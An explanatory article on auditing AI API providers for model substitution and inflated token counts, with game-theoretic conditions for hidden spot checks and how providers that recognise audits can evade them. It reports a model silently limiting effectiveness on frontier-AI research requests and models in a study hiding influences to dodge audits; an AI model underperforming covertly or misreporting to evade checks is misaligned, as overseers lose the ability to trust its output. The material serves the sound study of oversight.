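# Incentive-compatible auditing of AI providers when audits look like ordinary use

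## What can an AI provider misreport, and why hide the audit?

Incentive-compatible auditing of AI providers is the design of checks under which a provider earns most by reporting honestly. A provider is a company that answers requests with an AI model and reports which model wrote each answer, how much text the model processed and, if some current proposals succeed, how much tax the company owes on the answer. Outsiders can't easily check these reports, because the computing happens on the provider's own machines. The subject draws on recent computer science about paid AI services and on an older economic theory of inspection, which deals with tax offices, arms inspectors and others who check on people with a reason to lie. Its central question is when occasional hidden checks, each on a single request, are enough to make lying unprofitable.

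### One paid request

Businesses mostly reach AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback* shows a typical request. The customer's program sends a short greeting, the name of the Claude model it wants (claude-fable-5) and a limit of 1,024 tokens on the answer. A token is the unit in which a large language model (LLM) reads and writes text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The reply includes the answer, the name of the model that produced it and token counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple scheme in which the customer then pays a fixed price per token.

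The customer can't see what happens between sending a request and receiving the response. Many customers don't buy from the model's maker but from a relay (also called a gateway), which resells access to several companies' models. Encryption doesn't protect them from the relay. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the relay decrypts each request before forwarding it, so it can change the instructions, pick another model, and write anything in the data fields. For the customer, the relay is the provider, because it takes the money and makes the report.

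Hidden reasoning tokens widen the gap between what customers pay for and what they can see. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their makers usually keep it secret. *CoIn* (2025) explains that customers receive only the answer tokens but pay for the reasoning tokens too. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that four OpenAI models of the time generated 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for each answer token. For o3, the ratio was about 25 and the price was $40 per million tokens, so a 1,000-token answer cost roughly $1.05, but the tokens the customer could see accounted for only four cents of that. Prices have changed since, but reasoning is still kept secret. For example, Anthropic's current Fable models block requests that try to extract it.

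Quantization means running a model at lower numerical precision, for example with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It saves memory and computing time and usually reduces quality only slightly. It is an honest engineering choice if the provider discloses it, but the savings also make it tempting to do without telling users.

### Three kinds of false report

The most familiar false report names a better model than the one that ran. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list the usual replacements: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, or a model from another family. The provider keeps the savings in running costs, while the customer pays a premium price for a worse answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, worry that substitution could also harm researchers who publish results under the name of a model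 that may never have produced them, and damage the reputation of that model's maker. The customer sees only the text and a model name that the provider supplied. Asking the model what it is doesn't settle much, because a hidden instruction can supply the answer. Close reading doesn't settle much either if the provider swaps models on only some requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) describes as "invisible in any single response".

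A provider can also run the right model but overstate the number of tokens used. It gains the price of every token it invents, and the customer loses the same amount. The customer can recount the visible text, but the result is not fully conclusive because the same text can split into tokens in several valid ways (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026, *Position*). The customer cannot recount the hidden reasoning. On the o3 figures above, overstating the reasoning count by a tenth would have earned the provider about ten cents per request without changing the answer.

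Sun and colleagues put both kinds of cheating into one formula. Leaving out their terms for tool use, let N be the true number of tokens, N′ the number reported, c the fair cost per token of the advertised model and c′ the cost of the model that ran. The provider's gain from the false report, written g from here on, is

g = N′c − Nc′ = (N′ − N)c + N(c − c′).

The second form is a rearrangement that separates the two lies. Its first term is the profit from the false count, and its second is the profit from the cheaper model. An honest provider has N′ = N and c′ = c, so it earns only its normal margin.

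Padding is a similar but separate problem, in which a provider quietly makes the model write longer answers but counts them correctly. The customer overpays, but the count is accurate, so an audit that only checks reports would find nothing wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested 15 services for padding and flagged 7, but stressed that they could not prove any provider did it on purpose.

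The remaining kind of false report goes to a public authority, and it understates use instead of overstating it. If governments taxed AI use by the token, as Irwin and colleagues propose, a provider would want to overcharge its customers but declare fewer tokens to the tax office. It would keep the unpaid tax at the public's expense. Customers would have no reason to notice, because their bills wouldn't change. The authority would see only the declaration unless someone else kept records. Customers' invoices are one such record, and anyone able to compare them with the declaration could see that the token counts don't match.

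### Why an announced inspection fails

If an auditor tests a provider openly, from a known account or with a published list of questions, the provider can give those requests the advertised model and an exact count, and treat all other requests however it likes. Cai and colleagues describe this problem for public benchmark questions, which a provider can learn to recognise. If one request in a thousand is a test and the provider can spot every test, it can misreport the other 999 and still pass with a perfect score. A more accurate test or a bigger fine wouldn't help, because the provider reports honestly on every request that is tested.

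Zhang and colleagues avoided contacting the resellers they were auditing, because they thought contact could change how the services behaved.

The remedy is to make audited requests indistinguishable from ordinary ones, so that the provider can't tell whether a request will be audited until after it has answered and reported. The auditor can pose as a customer and send the request itself, or select a real customer's request afterward. Either way, a provider that cheats on ordinary requests will also cheat on audited ones at the same rate. The auditor can publish how often it audits, what it checks and how large the penalty is, as long as the provider can't tell which requests will be audited.

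### The players and their incentives

Auditing an AI provider can involve four parties. The provider chooses how to serve each request and what to report. The customer pays and relies on the report. The auditor, which may be an independent firm, a regulator or a group of customers, checks some of the reports. The authority receives declarations about tax or compliance and may have legal power to punish false ones. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, provides terms for describing how these parties will act.

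Rules are incentive-compatible when honest behaviour is in each participant's interest. If a false count earns ten cents and carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50 penalty, the expected penalty is fifty cents, so a provider that cares about money will count honestly.

A dominant strategy is a choice at least as good as every alternative, whatever the other players do. Honest counting is dominant for a provider if it pays at least as well as lying, whether or not its rivals lie.

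A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Two resellers that both serve a cheap model under an expensive model's name can be in equilibrium. Customers can't see the difference, so a reseller that switched to the expensive model would only raise its own costs.

Commitment is an auditor's binding promise to follow its announced rule even when auditing no longer seems worth the cost. For example, an auditor that has committed to checking one request in a hundred keeps doing so after a year of catching nobody.

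The reseller example shows that an equilibrium can be bad, but the same rules can also have both a good equilibrium and a bad one. Suppose an auditor who can't see true token counts sends two providers the same requests and fines whichever reports more tokens. Inflating the count earns a provider 10, and the fine is 30. If both are honest, each gains 0, and neither has a reason to inflate alone because it would end up with 10 − 30 = −20. If both inflate by the same amount, neither is fined and each keeps 10, which a provider would lose by switching to honest reporting alone. Both situations are Nash equilibria, and the rules don't determine which one the providers end up in.

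Now suppose the auditor checks each provider's count against the truth on hidden requests, often enough that inflating costs 15 in expected penalties. Inflating then yields 10 − 15 = −5 regardless of what the rival does, and honesty yields 0, so honesty is a dominant strategy. This is a stronger guarantee because the provider doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, and the auditor doesn't have to hope that the market settles on the better outcome.

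The definition does require the auditor to commit in advance, though. The auditor is also a player, and if it can stop auditing at any time, the provider's best choice depends on whether the auditor has stopped. A binding promise makes the auditor's behaviour part of the rules. The definition also covers only a provider acting alone, so it doesn't protect against two parties who cheat together.

### What field tests have found

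Researchers have tested commercial services from the outside, mostly by comparing their answers with those from the model maker's own API. The 2026 studies all found some services whose answers didn't match.

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers with undocumented sources, whose addresses appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested three of these services on eight models each. Of the 24 combinations, 11 looked like a different model from the one advertised. GPT-5 from two of the services resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers. The identification method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases in a controlled trial, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. Cost-cutting doesn't explain all of them either, because in four the apparent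 replacement was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as full GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten gateways. The paper's classifier attributed only 13% of the "GPT-5" answers from the worst gateway to GPT-5, compared with 97% of those from the official service. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published prices and reported usage implied, and two charged more, by 7.6% and 62.8%. *KBF* (2026) covered six platforms and flagged 7 of 28 model offerings.

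The newest study, by Wu and colleagues, covers 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices and two of the ten that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of those nine relays failed again, three passed, and two others failed for the first time. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens and three relays reported around 4,400. At one of the five, account balances confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

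None of these samples is random, so they can't be used to estimate how common substitution is across the market. They also cover only resellers. The tests use the official API as the reference, so they can't show whether the model makers themselves substitute models.

### Deliberate, accidental or disclosed

A mismatch can have causes other than cheating, which weakens it as evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control alongside misrepresentation as possible causes, and Cai and colleagues add load balancing, where a provider moves requests to a less busy version of the model. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings and default instructions. Many tests compare a service with a single reference configuration, so, as *CertClaim* (2026) points out, they can flag an honest provider's change of deployment as a substitution.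 Wu and colleagues found several such cases. The relay with the largest token surplus appeared to wrap every request in instructions for a coding assistant, which could account for both the extra tokens and the odd answers. Another relay was no longer flagged once the team stopped counting refusals as wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "deceptive model claims" for the mismatch between label and evidence, and say explicitly that it doesn't establish intent.

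Intent matters less in designing penalties than in a fraud trial. A provider that accidentally sends requests to the wrong model still makes a false report, and a penalty gives it a reason to check its routing. The main danger is penalising a provider whose report was true.

Disclosed routing is different because the provider's report is true. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that some requests to the Fable models, such as those about offensive cybersecurity, go to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic notifies the customer, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and bills that answer at the Opus rate. API customers get this switching only if they opt in.

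The arrangement was less open at first. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) that the model would, without notifying the user, "limit effectiveness" on requests about developing frontier LLMs, the blogger Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Researchers protested, and within days the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. The episode doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of false report, because Anthropic had published the policy and its stated aim was to restrict certain uses rather than to save money. But customers had no way to know when an answer had been weakened,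 and an audit that checked only the model name could have found it correct.

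## When is honest reporting a dominant strategy?

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy when, whatever other providers do, the average penalty that a lie adds is at least as large as the gain from the lie. The corresponding inequality follows from the definitions in a few lines of arithmetic and isn't attributable to any one paper. Most of the difficulty is in satisfying the assumptions, because a reasonable-looking audit scheme can accidentally violate several of them.

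### One request

A provider has answered a request and must report how many tokens it used, without knowing whether the auditor will check this request. Four quantities matter besides the gain g. The audit probability p is the chance that the auditor checks the request. The detection probability d is the chance that an audit flags a false report, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that an audit flags an honest one. The penalty F is what the provider loses whenever an audit flags a report, rightly or wrongly.

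An honest report brings in nothing extra and carries a small risk. The audit happens with probability p, goes wrong with probability f and then costs F, so honesty costs pfF on average. A false report earns g and costs pdF on average. Honesty is at least as good when

−pfF ≥ g − pdF,

which rearranges to

p(d − f)F ≥ g.

The left side is the penalty that lying adds to what an honest provider would already lose to false alarms. If a test rejects honest and false reports equally often, d equals f, so the left side is zero and raising the penalty does not deter lying.

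The provider's total profit is the sum of its profits on each request. If honesty is the better choice on every request, it is the better choice overall. The profit on each request does not depend on what rivals do, so honesty is then the provider's best choice regardless of their behavior, which makes it a dominant strategy.

False alarms make honest providers lose money even when the inequality holds. At the smallest penalty that works, an honest provider loses fg/(d − f) per request on average. Auditing more often doesn't reduce this loss, because the extra false alarms offset the smaller penalty. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.03, the loss is about 3% of what a provider would gain by lying, which is tolerable. If f rises to 0.3, the loss is half of that gain. The inequality compares honest reports with false ones but doesn't account for providers leaving the market, so a noisy test with heavy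 penalties could satisfy it and still drive honest companies away.

Many schemes also make a detected liar give back the gain, for example by refunding an inflated bill. With no false alarms, the lie then earns g only if the auditor misses it, so its average value is (1 − pd)g − pdF. Honesty is at least as good when

F ≥ g(1 − pd)/(pd).

This equals g/(pd) − g, so the refund lowers the necessary penalty by g. If the auditor detects half of all lies, the refund halves the penalty, from 2g to g. If it detects only a few in a million, the penalty is hundreds of thousands of times g either way, so the refund makes almost no difference.

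The refund version is common in the literature. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives it for AI agents that must justify their actions to an auditor, and adds terms for the cost of preparing an honest or a misleading justification. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) gives it for a firm facing an inspector in a single period. The simplest form is in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020), by Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, which studies applicants for scarce social services. An applicant caught lying loses the benefit, which is worth 1, and pays a fine c. If the agency can audit B of the k successful applicants, nobody gains by lying when (1 + c)B/k ≥ 1. Setting g = 1, F = c, p = B/k and d = 1 in the refund formula gives the same inequality.

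### Three thousand audits in a billion requests

Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 of a provider's billion requests, an audit exposes a false report 90% of the time, there are no false alarms, and each lie earns a fifth of a cent. Then p is 0.000003, pd is 0.0000027, and the penalty must be at least

F = $0.002 / 0.0000027 ≈ $741

for each detected false report. A refund rule would reduce this by $0.002.

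The penalty for a lie that gains a fifth of a cent has to be as high as $741 because this auditor misses about 370,000 lies for each one it detects, and together those earn roughly $741. A provider that lied on every request would gain $2 million and could expect 2,700 penalties, which also total $2 million. Any penalty above $741 therefore makes lying unprofitable on average. The required penalty rises in proportion to the gain, so the overstated reasoning count described earlier, worth about ten cents a request, would require a penalty of about $37,000.

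Existing penalties are rarely this steep. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions two real formulas. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, and Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. A penalty of ten times the gain satisfies the condition only if the auditor detects at least a tenth of all lies, which at d = 0.9 means checking 111 million of the billion requests. Virginia's formula works much better for tiny lies because the flat fee doesn't shrink with the gain. At $100 per detected lie, about 22,000 audits would be enough.

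*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor pose as an ordinary user and then require the provider to prove cryptographically how it produced the answer. The paper's figure of 3,000 audits rests on a deliberately pessimistic assumption that an audit exposes a false response only 1% of the time. If the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, each audit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves, so the audits add little overhead for a service that handles billions.

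But catching a cheat once is a different goal from making every lie unprofitable. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. The same audits would have only about a 3% chance of catching a provider that lied on 0.1% of queries. The inequality still covers that provider, but it requires a much larger penalty. With d at 1% instead of 90%, the penalty for a $0.002 lie rises from $741 to about $67,000.

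### The lie that sets the penalty

Real providers can lie in many ways. They can overstate a count by 1% or by half, or run a slightly compressed copy of a model or a different model altogether. The gain and the chance of detection vary from lie to lie, and the penalty has to deter all of them.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out the smallest penalty that does so. The setting is insurance for businesses that let AI agents take risky actions such as issuing refunds. The business declares which model its agent runs on, and the contract charges more for unreliable models, so it can save money by declaring a reliable model and running a worse one. For each model that a business might declare, the theorem takes every other model it might really be running, divides the gain from that false declaration by the chance of detecting it, and picks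 the largest result. In the symbols used here, without false alarms, honesty is dominant if and only if

F ≥ the largest value of g/(pd) among all the available lies.

The "if" part follows from applying the comparison above to each lie. The "only if" part holds because, under any smaller penalty, the lie with the largest ratio is still profitable. In Chen's worked example, a business handles $1,000 of refunds and pays $500 if it declares the reliable model or $700 if it admits to using the unreliable one. The lie saves $200 and the insurer detects it 30% of the time, so the minimum penalty is $200/0.3, or about $667.

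The largest lie does not always have the largest ratio. Suppose again that the auditor runs 3,000 audits. Swapping in a different model earns the provider $0.002, and an audit detects it 90% of the time. Serving a mildly compressed copy earns only $0.0005, but an audit detects it just 5% of the time. Deterring the swap takes a penalty of $741, while deterring the compression takes about $3,300, even though it earns a quarter as much. If the auditor set the penalty just high enough to deter the more lucrative fraud, the compressed copy would still be profitable.

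If a profitable lie has no chance of detection, no finite penalty deters it, because the expected penalty is always zero. Chen lists three remaining options: improve the test, stop accepting the report that makes the lie possible, or tolerate the lie. For token counts, the second option might mean charging a flat price per answer, so that there is no count to inflate. A lie with a tiny chance of detection is almost as difficult to deter, because the required penalty grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

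The theorem assumes that an honest business never pays a penalty and that each business runs one model for the whole contract. It therefore doesn't cover a reseller that swaps models on one request in five, although the per-request condition still applies if the auditor can test individual requests. The theorem also treats g as everything the false report changes. Chen adds any discount on the insurance premium to the gain, and an auditor of AI providers would have to add, say, a lower licence fee for companies that declare little traffic.

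### A penalty for each violation

The condition rests on five assumptions. The penalty applies to each detected violation separately. The provider can pay it. The provider is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit. And the audit probability depends neither on what the provider reports nor on what other providers do. (If the provider can recognise some audits, the probability is lower on the requests where it lies, and the penalty must rise to match.)

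Suppose the contract drops the first assumption and sets one penalty of $741 for cheating, however many false reports the audits turn up. The chance of at least one detection after m lies is 1 − (1 − pd)^m, which can never exceed 1, while the gain keeps growing with m. With the numbers from the example:

| False reports | Gain | Average penalty at $741 per detection | Average penalty at $741 in total |
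|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.002 | $0.002 | $0.002 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $200 | $175 |
| 1 million | $2,000 | $2,000 | $691 |
| 1 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $741 |

If a provider pays only one penalty however many of its lies are detected, it breaks even on one lie and earns almost $2 million on a billion. The penalty doesn't deter a provider from cheating on everything, because once one lie is detected, the others add nothing to the penalty.

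A single penalty can still deter lying, but it must now be at least as large as the most the provider could gain by lying on every request, which is $2 million here. A provider that sent one request to the wrong model by mistake would owe the same amount. Banning a provider after its first detected lie has the same weakness. The ban costs the provider only its future profits, so large-scale cheating is profitable whenever it earns more than that before the auditor notices.

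### A provider that can pay and does the sums

When a provider has limited funds, separate penalties again amount to a single capped one. A reseller that lies on all billion requests can expect to owe $2 million. If everything it owns is worth $500,000, it can't lose more than that, and it comes out $1.5 million ahead. Raising F makes no difference, since the reseller already couldn't pay the lower amount. An auditor can require the provider to deposit a stake in advance, but the stake has to cover the largest fraud the provider could commit. In the example, that is slightly over $2 million, because the number of detections varies around 2,700. The provider also has to top up the stake as penalties reduce it.

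The assumption of risk-neutrality is less fragile. A risk-neutral provider treats a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 as a cost of one dollar. Most companies would pay somewhat more than a dollar to avoid that risk, and if there are no false alarms, such a company will report honestly at a lower penalty than the formula gives. But the formula's penalty may not deter people who ignore small chances. A sales manager who pads 1,000 bills by ten cents gains $100 and runs a 0.27% risk of a $37,000 penalty. The expected penalty is about equal to the gain, but a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's margin may well treat 0.27% as zero. Large-scale cheating is much harder to misjudge in this way. With a billion false reports, the number of detections will almost certainly fall between 2,550 and 2,850, so the total penalty is fairly predictable.

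### An audit rate that ignores the report

An auditor who can run only a few audits will want to use them where they seem to matter most, and the reports are an obvious guide. A tax office might concentrate on the providers that declare the most tokens. A provider that under-reports its tokens then lowers both its tax and its chance of being audited.

To see how much this matters, let p₁ be the audit probability after an honest report and p₂ the probability after a false one. The earlier comparison becomes

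(p₂d − p₁f)F ≥ g.

If the false report avoids all audits, p₂ is zero and the left side can't be positive, so no penalty can deter it. If there are also false alarms, the left side is negative, and the provider benefits from lying even when the lie earns nothing directly, because it avoids the risk of a false alarm.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study such a case. (This is not the team that tested the shadow APIs.) A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer. To check a rating, a verifier changes that part and measures how often the answer changes. The model loses points based on the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence. This scoring method rewards accurate ratings when the choice of which ratings to audit doesn't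 depend on the ratings themselves.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the verifier doesn't have the resources to check every part and checks only those the model rates highest, truthful ratings are no longer the model's uniquely best reply, as long as at least two parts have an influence strictly between 0 and 1. The reason is that the verifier's measurements are noisy. If changing a part flips the answer half the time, its influence, and so its truthful rating, is 0.5. But three trials can only give 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the model loses points whenever the verifier checks that part, even if its rating is exactly right. This loss plays the same role as the false-alarm rate, and the model can avoid it by rating the part at zero so that the verifier doesn't check it.

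They also computed what a perfectly calculating reporter would do on 4,000 cases built from four standard question sets. When the audit rate followed the ratings, the reporter rated 37% of the influential parts at zero. Paying a bonus for each confirmed part backfired, because the reporter began to claim influence for parts that had none, typically rating them at about 0.39. When the audit rate did not depend on the ratings, all of its reports were truthful. About 98% were truthful under a mixed rule, in which the verifier spread 10% of its budget evenly over all parts and allocated the rest according to the ratings. This rule required no extra audits.

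Real language models followed the incentives less closely. Five commercial models switched almost completely between hiding the truth and telling it when the prompt listed the expected reward for each option. When the prompt only described the audit rule, few worked out what the rule implied. A company with accountants and a lot of money at stake probably behaves more like the calculating reporter.

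The proof behind the 10% floor covers fewer cases than the simulations. It compares complete honesty with complete suppression, and Zhang and colleagues checked partial distortions only numerically. Neither this paper nor Chen's studies provider companies. The reporter here is a model describing its own reasoning, and in Chen's paper it is a business insuring its agents. A model that hides an influence gains only fewer checks, so a small floor is enough to make honesty the better choice, whereas a provider that understates its tokens also keeps the tax. If the tax office in the earlier example reserved 300 of its 3,000 audits as a floor and a low declaration faced only those, the penalty for that lie would have to rise tenfold, to about $7,400. Some floor is necessary, but nothing in the paper implies that 10% is the right size for a market where money is at stake.

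Letting the report influence the chance of an audit can sometimes help. In the inequality above, a higher p₂ makes lying less attractive, so checking unusually large bills more often helps against a provider that inflates them. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) applies this idea to students who grade one another's work, varying the rate of checks with the grades while still aiming to make honesty dominant. The auditor has to avoid any rule under which some profitable lie lowers the chance of an audit. The simplest way to be sure of that is to use a rate that doesn't depend on the report, particularly when the same provider has a reason to overstate to its customers and understate to the tax office.

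### An audit rate that ignores other providers

Even under a rule that treats every report fairly, honesty can stop being dominant when providers share an auditor with limited time, although the test and the penalty stay the same. Suppose ten providers each send in one bill, and the auditor can check only one, which it picks at random from the bills that look inflated. Inflating earns 10, an audit always exposes it, and the penalty is 50. A provider that inflates alone is certain to be audited and ends up with 10 − 50 = −40. If all ten inflate, each has a one-in-ten chance of an audit and keeps 10 − 5 = 5 on average, which it would lose by switching to honesty. Universal honesty and universal inflation are therefore both Nash equilibria, and honesty is not dominant.

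Das and colleagues prove a general version for a large population of applicants who can claim to belong to better-paid categories. With n applicants, everyone claiming the top category is an equilibrium under every audit rule the budget allows if that budget is at most n × g/p, where g is the gain from claiming the top category instead of the next one down and p is the penalty. For the ten providers, this threshold is 10 × 10/50, or two audits, and the auditor could run only one, so better targeting would not have removed the bad equilibrium. With a larger budget, Das and colleagues can remove it by making the audit rule depend on the overall mix of reports, for instance by using the whole budget to audit the top category when too many people claim it. The auditor must then know how many honest claims to expect, which a regulator of a new and fast-changing market may not.

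*Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) identifies the source of the problem in a similar model. When the administrator has enough budget to audit everyone, it faces each recipient in a separate contest. A tighter budget links these contests, because auditing one recipient leaves fewer audits for the others, and honest reporting can't be a dominant strategy when the contests are linked.

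Estornell and colleagues give an example of each kind. In one setting, everyone whose score passes a threshold gets the benefit, and the agency divides its audits equally among the suspicious applications. Each liar is less likely to be audited when more people lie, so the researchers use a weaker standard, which asks only whether anyone gains by lying when everyone else is honest. In the other setting, exactly k people get the benefit, and the agency audits each of them with probability B/k, however many of them lied. Estornell and colleagues show that this uniform auditing is the best policy even by the dominant-strategy standard.

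For AI providers, the equivalent is a fixed audit rate for each company, such as three requests in every million. A fixed number of audits doesn't keep that rate constant, even if the auditor chooses requests blindly from the whole market. If rivals' growth doubles total traffic to two billion requests, 3,000 audits cover half the share they did before, and the penalty has to rise from $741 to $1,481. An auditor that can't add staff as traffic grows must set the penalty high enough for the lowest rate that might occur. For the ten providers and their single audit, that means a penalty of 100 instead of 50, which makes inflating no better than honesty even when every provider inflates.

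*Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (Sychrovsky, Desai and Loebl, 2023) suggests another remedy, using the example of minor traffic offences in Prague, where the authorities drop well over 100,000 cases a year because time runs out. A driver who ignores a fine faces little risk as long as most others ignore theirs. The paper proposes that the city publicly rank offenders by how much they have paid and prosecute those at the bottom first. If nobody forgets to act, the driver at the bottom pays to escape certain prosecution, which exposes the next driver, and so on until everyone pays. This lets a small staff enforce many fines, but paying is an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy, because a driver who expects enough others to forget or miscalculate can still do better by not paying.

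Comparing providers with one another creates a similar dependence, as in the earlier example of two providers and a fine for the higher count. Economists have studied this approach, called peer prediction, mainly as a way to get people to grade essays or label images carefully. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why it can't guarantee honesty. If each grader's reward depends on agreeing with the others, careful grading is an equilibrium, but so is any easier habit that everyone shares, such as giving high marks to long essays. The paper proves that, in a broad class of schemes based only on the graders' reports, none can ensure that the honest equilibrium gives every grader the highest reward.

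The alternative is to have a teaching assistant grade a random sample of the essays, reward students for matching the assistant's grades on those, and give a flat reward for grading the rest. A student's reward then doesn't depend on how other students grade, so honest grading can be a dominant strategy.

Gao and colleagues show that the stronger guarantee needs no more checking, and usually less, than a hybrid that uses spot checks and also rewards agreement on the unchecked essays. This holds for all the peer-prediction methods they could apply their theorem to, and *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) restates the result as a comparison of two minimum checking rates. The hybrid's reward for agreement gives students a reason to follow the lazy shared habit, whereas the flat payment doesn't, so the hybrid's spot checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of grading properly. The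 theorem doesn't carry over directly to providers, who want to earn g rather than save effort. Still, an auditor who can establish the truth on a few hidden requests has little reason to add penalties for disagreeing with rivals.

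## What if the provider can partly tell audits from ordinary requests?

The condition p(d − f)F ≥ g uses the same audit probability for every request. But a provider that notices clues such as exam-like wording or a new account can revise that probability before deciding whether to lie. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a provider like this, whose chance of swapping in another model may depend on the prompt and on earlier requests. Such a provider lies only when an audit seems unlikely, so the penalty must be large enough to deter it from lying on those requests.

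### Updating the audit probability

Let s be any feature of a request that the provider can see. Let a(s) be the share of audits that have this feature, and u(s) the share of ordinary requests that have it. Out of N requests, pN are audits, and pa(s)N of those have the feature. The other (1 − p)N requests are ordinary, and (1 − p)u(s)N of those have it. The chance that a request with feature s is an audit is therefore

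pa(s) / (pa(s) + (1 − p)u(s)).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. The penalty calculations below follow from it and don't come from any particular paper. With no false alarms (f = 0), a lie on such a request earns g and brings an average penalty of dF times the updated probability. The provider gains by lying wherever that average penalty is below g. If a(s) equals u(s), the feature is uninformative and the formula gives p again.

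Suppose the auditor checks one request in a thousand, an audit exposes 90% of lies, and each lie earns the provider a fifth of a cent. If the provider can't tell audits from ordinary requests, a penalty of $2.22 is enough to deter lying. Now suppose the provider uses a classifier, a program that flags likely audits, and it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are audits, and 989,010 of the 999,000 ordinary requests go unflagged. If the classifier flags half the audits, the other 500 are among the unflagged requests, so an unflagged request has a 1 in 1,979 chance of being an audit. The penalty needed to deter lying on unflagged requests is then $4.40, roughly double. If the classifier flags 99% of audits, only ten go unflagged, the chance falls to 1 in 98,902, and the penalty needed is $220, about 99 times the original.

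When audits are rare, the penalty rises by a factor of about u(s)/a(s). In the earlier example, with 3,000 audits in a billion requests, the same 99% classifier would raise the penalty from $741 to about $73,000.

A classifier that is poor at picking out audits can still help the provider, which only needs to find a large group of requests that contains very few audits. Even when the classifier spots 99% of audits, about ten in every eleven requests it flags come from ordinary customers. The provider answers all the flagged requests honestly and gives up 1% of its fraud.

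Recognition also reduces the chance of catching a cheat at all. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study fairness audits in which the auditor plants k questions whose true answers it knows. If the provider falsifies m of its n answers, and each planted question escapes recognition with probability q, the auditor catches it with probability

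1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

On Guo and colleagues' assumptions, 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests. By the same reasoning, if the provider recognises 99% of audits, so that q is 0.01, the chance drops to about 3%.

### Why a small average difference isn't enough

An auditor can't make its audits match ordinary traffic perfectly, but it might come close. The total variation distance, δ, is a common measure of how far apart the two are. For any group of requests, we can subtract the share of audits that fall into it from the share of ordinary requests that do. The largest such difference across all groups is δ. It is 0 when the two kinds of traffic are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

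A small δ does limit the total fraud. Suppose the auditor sets the penalty at g/(pd), just enough for perfectly hidden audits, so that each audited lie costs the provider g/p on average. If the provider lies on every request with feature s, it gains Ng(pa(s) + (1 − p)u(s)) and pays Nga(s) in penalties. The difference is

Ng(1 − p)(u(s) − a(s)),

which is positive wherever the feature is more common among ordinary requests than among audits. Adding up all the profitable features gives Ng(1 − p)δ. With a billion requests, a gain of a fifth of a cent and a δ of 0.01, the provider makes about $20,000 from selective lying, or 1% of the $2 million it could make if nobody audited it.

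But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and a higher penalty may not restore it. Let U be the share of ordinary requests on which a/u is below some number c < 1. The corresponding share of audits is less than cU, so the two shares differ by more than (1 − c)U. They can't differ by more than δ, so U can't exceed δ/(1 − c). U can come arbitrarily close to that limit if the whole mismatch is concentrated in these requests.

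With δ at 0.01 and c at one half, up to 2% of ordinary traffic could need a penalty more than twice as high. Up to 1% could have a = 0, which means the auditor never sends requests of that kind, so no penalty deters lying on them.

The same δ can also be almost harmless. If a/u is 0.98 on half of ordinary traffic and 1.02 on the other half, δ is again 0.01, but a penalty about 2% higher is enough to deter lying everywhere. The penalty needed depends on the lowest value of a/u across all the features the provider can see, so the auditor can't work it out from δ alone.

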